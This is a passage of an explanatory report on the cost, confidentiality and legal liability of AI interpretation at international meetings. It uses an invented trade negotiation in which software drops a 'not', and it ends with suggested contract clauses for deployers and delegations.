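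A spoken error needs a spoken correction, which should also go into the record. For example, the chair might say: "At 3.42 the French channel announced that the delegation can accept inspections before March. The delegation said that it cannot." This gives the time of the error, the wrong version and the right one, and everyone who heard the mistake hears the correction. If staff only edit the transcript afterwards, the record will be right, but readers won't know why the French delegation left believing that it had won a concession.

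### Cost and access

The best argument for AI interpretation is that many meetings have no interpretation. A shortage of money prompted WHO's test, and ITU tests the software only at meetings that do not currently offer interpretation.

The shortage has worsened. By early 2025 the UN Office at Geneva could not hire outside interpreters, which left some meetings without full language coverage, according to Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility* (2026). Many meetings also lost interpreting into International Sign, which deaf delegates use. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned member states that the UN faced financial collapse because some had not paid their dues.

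AI interpretation is cheap by comparison. ITU put the cost of testing at about $150 to $300 an hour for all language combinations. But six monitors supervising the software would cost more than the software itself if each earned more than $25 to $50 an hour, and monitors with the skills of conference interpreters would presumably expect far more. Much of the saving therefore depends on leaving the software unsupervised, which is acceptable at a public lecture but not in a negotiation.

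For a delegate who knows no English, even flawed interpretation of a workshop may be much better than none. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes that delegates make when they work in a language they half understand, which nobody records. But unlike a delegate who understands nothing, one who hears a fluent but wrong sentence does not know to ask for help. ITU's decision to limit AI interpretation to general content that is neither sensitive nor technically complex is therefore sensible.

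The access argument can also be abused. A meeting may have no interpretation because of a real shortage or because managers have just cut the budget. An organisation could replace its interpreters without deciding to, by cutting funding for one type of meeting after another and then offering software as the only alternative. Member states could guard against this by asking each year which meetings had lost their human interpreters.

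Unequal quality is another problem. The committee that reviewed UN conferences in 2025 wanted every technology trial to respect parity among the six official languages. A system that does worse in Arabic, as those that ITU tried did, would give Arabic speakers worse interpretation even if it covered all six languages.

ITU also has cheaper options besides software. It has tried remote interpreting, in which interpreters work from another place. In January 2026 it proposed a pool of qualified local interpreters, partly to reduce its expenses. Member states would recommend the interpreters and ITU would assess them.

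### Confidentiality

Professional interpreters promise to keep what they hear at private meetings secret, but most AI interpretation sends the audio to cloud platforms, which are computers run by outside companies. ITU notes that this makes a security breach possible, even with encryption. It plans to reduce the risk by using AI interpretation only at meetings of low sensitivity and by telling participants about it.

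WHO relies more on contracts. An enterprise agreement can restrict what the vendor does with the data, whereas a free app comes with whatever terms the company has set. For its own meetings, WHO allows approved tools such as Microsoft's Copilot to take notes, but not services such as Otter.ai, because unapproved tools may expose sensitive information (Pujari, 2026, *External facing* entry on meetings that WHO hosts). At meetings hosted by others, WHO staff may accept the host's AI note-taker only if they treat everything they say as public. They may not accept it for sensitive or confidential discussions (Pujari, 2026, *External facing* entry on outside hosts).

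These rules bind WHO's staff, but a visiting delegate can still use a translation app on a phone, which sends what is said to a company that neither side has chosen. The organiser of a confidential meeting should therefore give every delegate a way to follow the discussion, since those who cannot follow it are the most likely to use such an app.

Software running offline on a computer in the room would keep the audio from the vendor. The organiser would have to test it separately, because a model small enough to run there may be less accurate than the vendor's online service.

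Confidentiality also conflicts with the need for recordings. Nobody can establish whether the speaker or the software was responsible for a sentence without a recording, but a recording is also a complete copy of a private negotiation that someone could steal or leak. Delegations could agree beforehand to each keep an encrypted copy of the original and the interpretation, open it only if one of them reports an error, and delete it once they have approved a written account of the meeting.

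## Who is legally responsible for a machine's mistranslation

If AI interpretation software reverses the meaning of a negotiator's statement, the side it misled will usually have no legal way to recover its loss. The vendor's contract is with the organiser of the meeting and may limit compensation to the vendor's fee. The EU's new product liability rules provide compensation for injured people, not for governments that agreed to unfavourable terms. The EU's AI Act does not list diplomacy among its high-risk uses. Courts rarely hear claims against foreign governments or UN agencies over a negotiation.

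An invented trade negotiation shows where each body of law stops. A country that imports beef is meeting a French-speaking country that exports it. The talks take place in an EU country, whose trade ministry has hired an AI interpretation service for a four-hour session. The importing country's minister says in English, "We will not cut the beef tariff before 2030." The software drops the "not", and the French-speaking delegation hears a promise to cut the tariff. In return, it gives up its demand for a larger import quota and tells its beef producers the good news. By the time the two sides compare written texts a fortnight later, three parties have lost something:

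- The exporting government has given up its quota demand, and the other side refuses to reopen the point.
- A meat company has spent $2 million on a cold store.
- A farmer has borrowed $50,000 to buy cattle.

### What the vendor's contract covers

Wordly's *Terms of Service* (2024) show what a customer accepts by default, but a large customer can negotiate its own contract, such as the enterprise agreements that WHO requires. The table applies the standard terms to the beef talks.

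| Standard term | Effect on the host ministry |
|---|---|
| Wordly supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that it will be accurate | The missing "not" is not a breach of contract |
| Wordly accepts no liability for indirect or consequential damage | The ministry cannot pass on the other parties' losses |
| Any remaining liability stops at the amount the customer paid | The ministry could recover $600 to $1,200, at the hourly cost ITU gave for its tests |
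| Wordly owes no confidentiality for error reports | A report that quotes the minister's sentence has no protection under the contract |
| Customers need Wordly's approval to publish benchmark results | The ministry cannot freely warn others with its own test data |
| Wordly may change the terms at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance | The ministry has to reread the terms before each meeting |

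Wordly does not specify whether the "amount paid" means one session or the whole subscription, but either would be far less than the cost of the cold store. It advertises accuracy "as high as 98-99%", but under its terms the written document is the entire agreement, so a customer would struggle to rely on the advertisement in court. The exclusions apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs the contract, does not let a company escape liability for its own fraud, for example, but a recognition error is not fraud.

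Some vendors instead restrict how their products are used. In the *AUSIT Position Statement*, published by the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, Hlavac (2025) quotes Signapse's warning to customers that the output of its AI sign-language tool is "not suitable for formal, legal, or official use". A ministry that used such a tool at a summit anyway would have difficulty holding the vendor responsible.

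AI providers' terms mostly leave the risk with the customer. Kaplan writes in *AI Interpretation Is Rising Fast* that most AI providers limit their liability and that responsibility for errors often falls on the organisation using the tool. She runs an interpreting company and has an interest in saying so, but Wordly's terms support her claim.

The exporting government, the company and the farmer have no such contract. Wordly's terms apply to anyone who uses the service, so a vendor might argue that delegates accepted them by listening on their phones. A delegate probably could not bind a government that way, and accepting the terms would only take rights away.

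Without a contract, people harmed by a mistranslation could sue for negligence under national law, but many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss. In the leading English case, from 1963, an advertising agency gave a client credit after the client's bank vouched for it, and lost money when the client failed. The judges accepted that careless words could make someone liable for financial loss, but the agency lost the case because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". A notice that interpretation is automatic and may contain errors could protect a host in the same way, although English law now requires such disclaimers to be reasonable.

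### The Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

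The new rules count software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and treat its developer as the manufacturer. If a cascade uses another company's speech recognition, that company can be liable alongside the vendor. If the vendor is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. A conference company that sells the service under its own brand counts as a manufacturer too.

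None of the three parties in the beef case could use these rules. Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim, which excludes the government and the meat company. The farmer is a natural person but has suffered the wrong kind of harm. The directive covers these kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
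- loss of data that the owner does not use for work

Financial loss without any of these, known as pure economic loss, does not qualify. Likewise, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents must compensate people for injuries but not for lost money. The farmer could claim only if the debt had led to a certified illness, and proving that the software had caused the illness would be very hard.

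The same mistake in a hospital would give the victim a much better case. Suppose a doctor says, "Do not take these with your heart tablets," and the software drops the "not". A patient who fell ill as a result would have suffered a personal injury. The vendor could not rely on its liability cap, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit liability. A court could also order the vendor to hand over evidence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that a court may presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. It may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

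The vendor could still argue that a mistranslated sentence is information and so does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument seems weak for translation software, because producing the sentence is what the software is for, but no court has applied the new rules yet. The vendor might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but that would be hard to maintain about missing negatives, which are a well-known fault.

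A patient can rely on the new rules against a private company only after their country has turned the directive into national law. By August 2026, according to Freeman and colleagues, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

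Interpretation services already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and those rules were less clear about whether software was a product. The new directive also excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a ministry that installs such a model on its own computers for secrecy may have no manufacturer to hold liable.

### The AI Act

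The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took effect in stages from 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and regulators can fine companies that break it, but it does not create a right to compensation for a mistranslation. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), stand-alone systems count as high-risk only if they serve a use listed under one of eight areas. The list is exhaustive, and diplomacy is not one of the areas. Classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends for the system, so adding a human monitor does not change it.

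| Setting | Closest use on the list | Is live AI interpretation high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade or diplomatic talks | None | No |
| Asylum interview | Helping officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications | Probably, if the vendor sells it for this purpose |
| Court hearing | Helping judges research and interpret facts and law | Unclear |

The asylum case depends on an exemption for preparatory tasks. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such a task. But under the Commission's draft, the exemption does not apply if the system's outputs materially influence an individual case. An official who decides an asylum claim on the basis of an interpreted interview is relying on such an output. Spoken interpreting is harder to fit into the entry on courts, where "interpret" refers to working out what the law means. NRPSI (2026), the UK register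 of public service interpreters, points out that the Act treats some AI systems in public administration and justice as high-risk, but this does not settle whether interpreting systems are among them.

An asylum office's use of a general meeting tool does not make the tool high-risk for its vendor. If the office's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, the Act can treat the office as the provider, with the provider's duties. An official who signs up for a cheap captioning service could therefore take on much more legal responsibility than the company that built it.

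The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so software that a defence ministry reserves for arms talks would fall outside it, but software used in ordinary trade talks would not. A narrower exclusion covers foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU, provided they protect fundamental rights.

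Even for asylum and courts, the high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because a law of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those duties include automatic logs, human oversight and a standard of accuracy. Logs would be useful in the beef case because they might show whether speech recognition or translation lost the "not". Since the talks are not high-risk, the Act does not require the host ministry or the vendor to keep logs.

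Two weaker duties already apply to the talks. The first, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act exempts software that does not substantially alter its input or the meaning of that input, so a vendor might argue that a translation needs no mark. Delegates cannot hear the mark anyway, and it does not show that a word is missing. The second duty is to support AI literacy by helping staff to understand the systems they use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also softened this one, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

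In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people and businesses prove fault in compensation claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) describes an October 2026 European Parliament debate on the subject in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer is unconvincing in the beef case, because the AI Act imposes hardly any duties there and offers no compensation. Reviving the directive might not help much either, since national law would still decide whether purely financial losses can be compensated.

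### The American rule on human review

American health-care law is stricter about machine translation. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, contains the rule. A health provider that the rule covers must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
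- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule was in force in this form on 20 July 2026. Under it, a careful reviewer would catch a missing "not" in a leaflet about heart tablets.

A separate provision covers speech and requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter when interpretation is necessary. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, the US health department describes machine translation as "text based". A hospital therefore cannot replace its interpreters with software and have someone check the transcript later. Patients may decline an interpreter, however.

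In her commentary *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, the health-care lawyer Nguyen (2026) reads the review duty as covering interpretation as well. The provision mentions only translation, which suggests that she reads it too broadly. She also finds the rules ambiguous, because they were not written with generative AI in mind. But a qualified interpreter must follow interpreters' ethical principles, including confidentiality, and it is hard to see how software could do that.

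In 2024 the department declined to require human review of every machine translation. In a letter that December, it accepted that human review might have to wait in an emergency, provided a translator did it "as soon as practicable". A California bill pending in May 2026 would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter.

The American rule does not apply to trade talks, but its test would suit them, since a sentence about a tariff and a date clearly needs to be accurate. Someone can review the translation before delegates hear it if the speaker pauses, as in consecutive interpreting, but not if the software translates while the minister is still talking.

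### Why courts may refuse to hear the case

If the exporting government sued the host ministry in the exporting country's courts, the ministry would plead state immunity. Courts in one country do not judge the sovereign acts of another, although most make an exception for commercial dealings. Hiring an interpretation service is commercial, so the vendor could probably sue over an unpaid bill, but hosting trade talks is much more likely to count as sovereign. The exporting government could instead sue in the host's courts, where this immunity would not apply, but it would have to prove negligence and overcome any disclaimer.

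International organisations have broader protection. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it agrees otherwise, and a 1947 convention gives agencies such as ITU and WHO similar protection. Both conventions also require the organisations to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as those over contracts. A vendor can expect arbitration because its contract provides for it, but a delegation that has no contract with the organisation may find no procedure to use. The organisation's immunity would not normally stop an injured person from suing the vendor.

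A government that is immune from court proceedings can still owe another government something under international law, but only if it has broken an obligation. An honest mistranslation does not break one unless the host had promised accurate interpretation.

The importing government would not have to cut its tariff either. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but a minister's spoken promise can sometimes bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway "would not make any difficulties" over Denmark's plans for Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to this assurance. Ihlen had written down his own words, so their content was not in doubt. In the beef talks, the minister's own words were a refusal, and a recording would prove it. The exporting government therefore bears the loss of its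 quota demand.

### Who should answer for the error

The law leaves most of the loss from a mistranslation with the people who relied on it. Hardly anyone defends this as a principle, but professional associations and vendors disagree about who should bear the loss instead.

The International Federation of Translators' *Position Paper of the FIT on the Use of AI in Interpreting* argues that a human interpreter can be held liable for errors but a device cannot, so a device's supplier should be liable for its failures. The paper was responding to a Czech bill that would let officials use a "certified technical device" in place of a court interpreter in immigration cases. The argument is persuasive because only the vendor can fix the software. But price is a serious obstacle. If one session in a thousand led to a $2 million claim, claims would cost the vendor an average of $2,000 a session,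 while the beef talks brought in at most $1,200. Vendors would have to charge much more or refuse such customers.

Vendors have replied mainly through terms and warnings that put the responsibility on the deployer. There is a good case for this, since the deployer knows what is at stake, chooses between software and people, and can pay for a monitor. Hlavac argues that clients must be told how far anyone is accountable for an AI tool's work, but does not assign all the blame to deployers. Most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable where accountability is unclear. The best objection to holding deployers responsible is that they cannot inspect the software or predict which sentence it will get wrong. Strict liability might also lead a small organisation to offer no interpretation, leaving delegates who need it worse off.

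Another view puts some responsibility on speakers, which is fair when they fail to correct an error they know about, but not for the error itself. Gorbachev corrected one within seconds, but the beef minister spoke clearly and could not understand the French. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *AI for Translation and Interpreting* (2025) endorses advice that users of generative AI should make sure the source text is flawless and explain its purpose and audience. Ministers could help by speaking in short sentences and saying "we refuse" instead of relying on a "not".

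A professional interpreter could also take responsibility by supervising the software, which would give delegates a named person bound by a professional code. NRPSI calls for human oversight in high-stakes settings and continuing professional accountability. However, in the earlier worked example, a monitor who caught 80% of serious errors had a 73% chance of missing at least one in an hour. A monitor who answers for all the software's errors would also take the blame for other people's decisions about speed, staffing and cost, much as Seymour did in Warsaw.

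The deployer should probably answer to the delegations first, because it is the one party both sides deal with and it can announce a correction at once. It should then be able to recover part of the cost from the vendor if the software performed worse than the vendor promised. This does not resolve the objection about small organisations, but they could limit AI interpretation to meetings where nobody is bargaining, as ITU does.

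### Clauses that would close the gaps

A deployer needs two documents, because the vendor's contract does not bind the delegations. The contract with the vendor should include these terms:

1. **Tested accuracy.** The vendor promises a maximum rate of serious errors in each language, measured on recordings that the deployer chooses. Serious errors include a lost negative and a wrong number, date or name. The deployer may publish the results.
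2. **A realistic cap.** The vendor pays for a repeat session with human interpreters, the investigation and the correction, up to a fixed sum such as $100,000, and carries insurance for it. Few insurers would cover the value of a lost trade concession, so it is better to leave that out than to argue about it later.
3. **Evidence.** The vendor keeps the source audio, any transcript, the output and the software's version number for an agreed period, and hands them over within a day of a complaint. The encrypted copies discussed in the last section could serve this purpose at a secret meeting.
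4. **Confidential error reports.** The vendor may use a report only to investigate and fix the error.
5. **Fixed terms.** The vendor cannot change the contract or the software during the talks without the deployer's consent.
6. **Arbitration.** Both sides accept a neutral arbitrator. An international organisation can agree to this without giving up its immunity from courts.

The second document is a short agreement that the delegations accept before the talks. It should name the official who receives complaints and announces corrections, and require the host to repeat a session if a serious error affected it. It should also set a sensible deadline for complaints. Under the Czech bill, a foreigner could object to the interpretation only until the end of the procedure. The federation points out that neither the foreigner nor the official would usually know both languages, so nobody could notice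 an error in time. In trade talks, the deadline should run from the day each delegation receives the recording and a written text.

The most useful clause for governments limits when delegations can rely on interpretation. It might read, "No delegation will act on or announce an interpreted offer until the speaker's delegation has confirmed it in writing." In the beef talks, the exporting delegation would have needed written confirmation of the tariff cut from the minister's staff before it gave up the quota demand or told its farmers about the offer.
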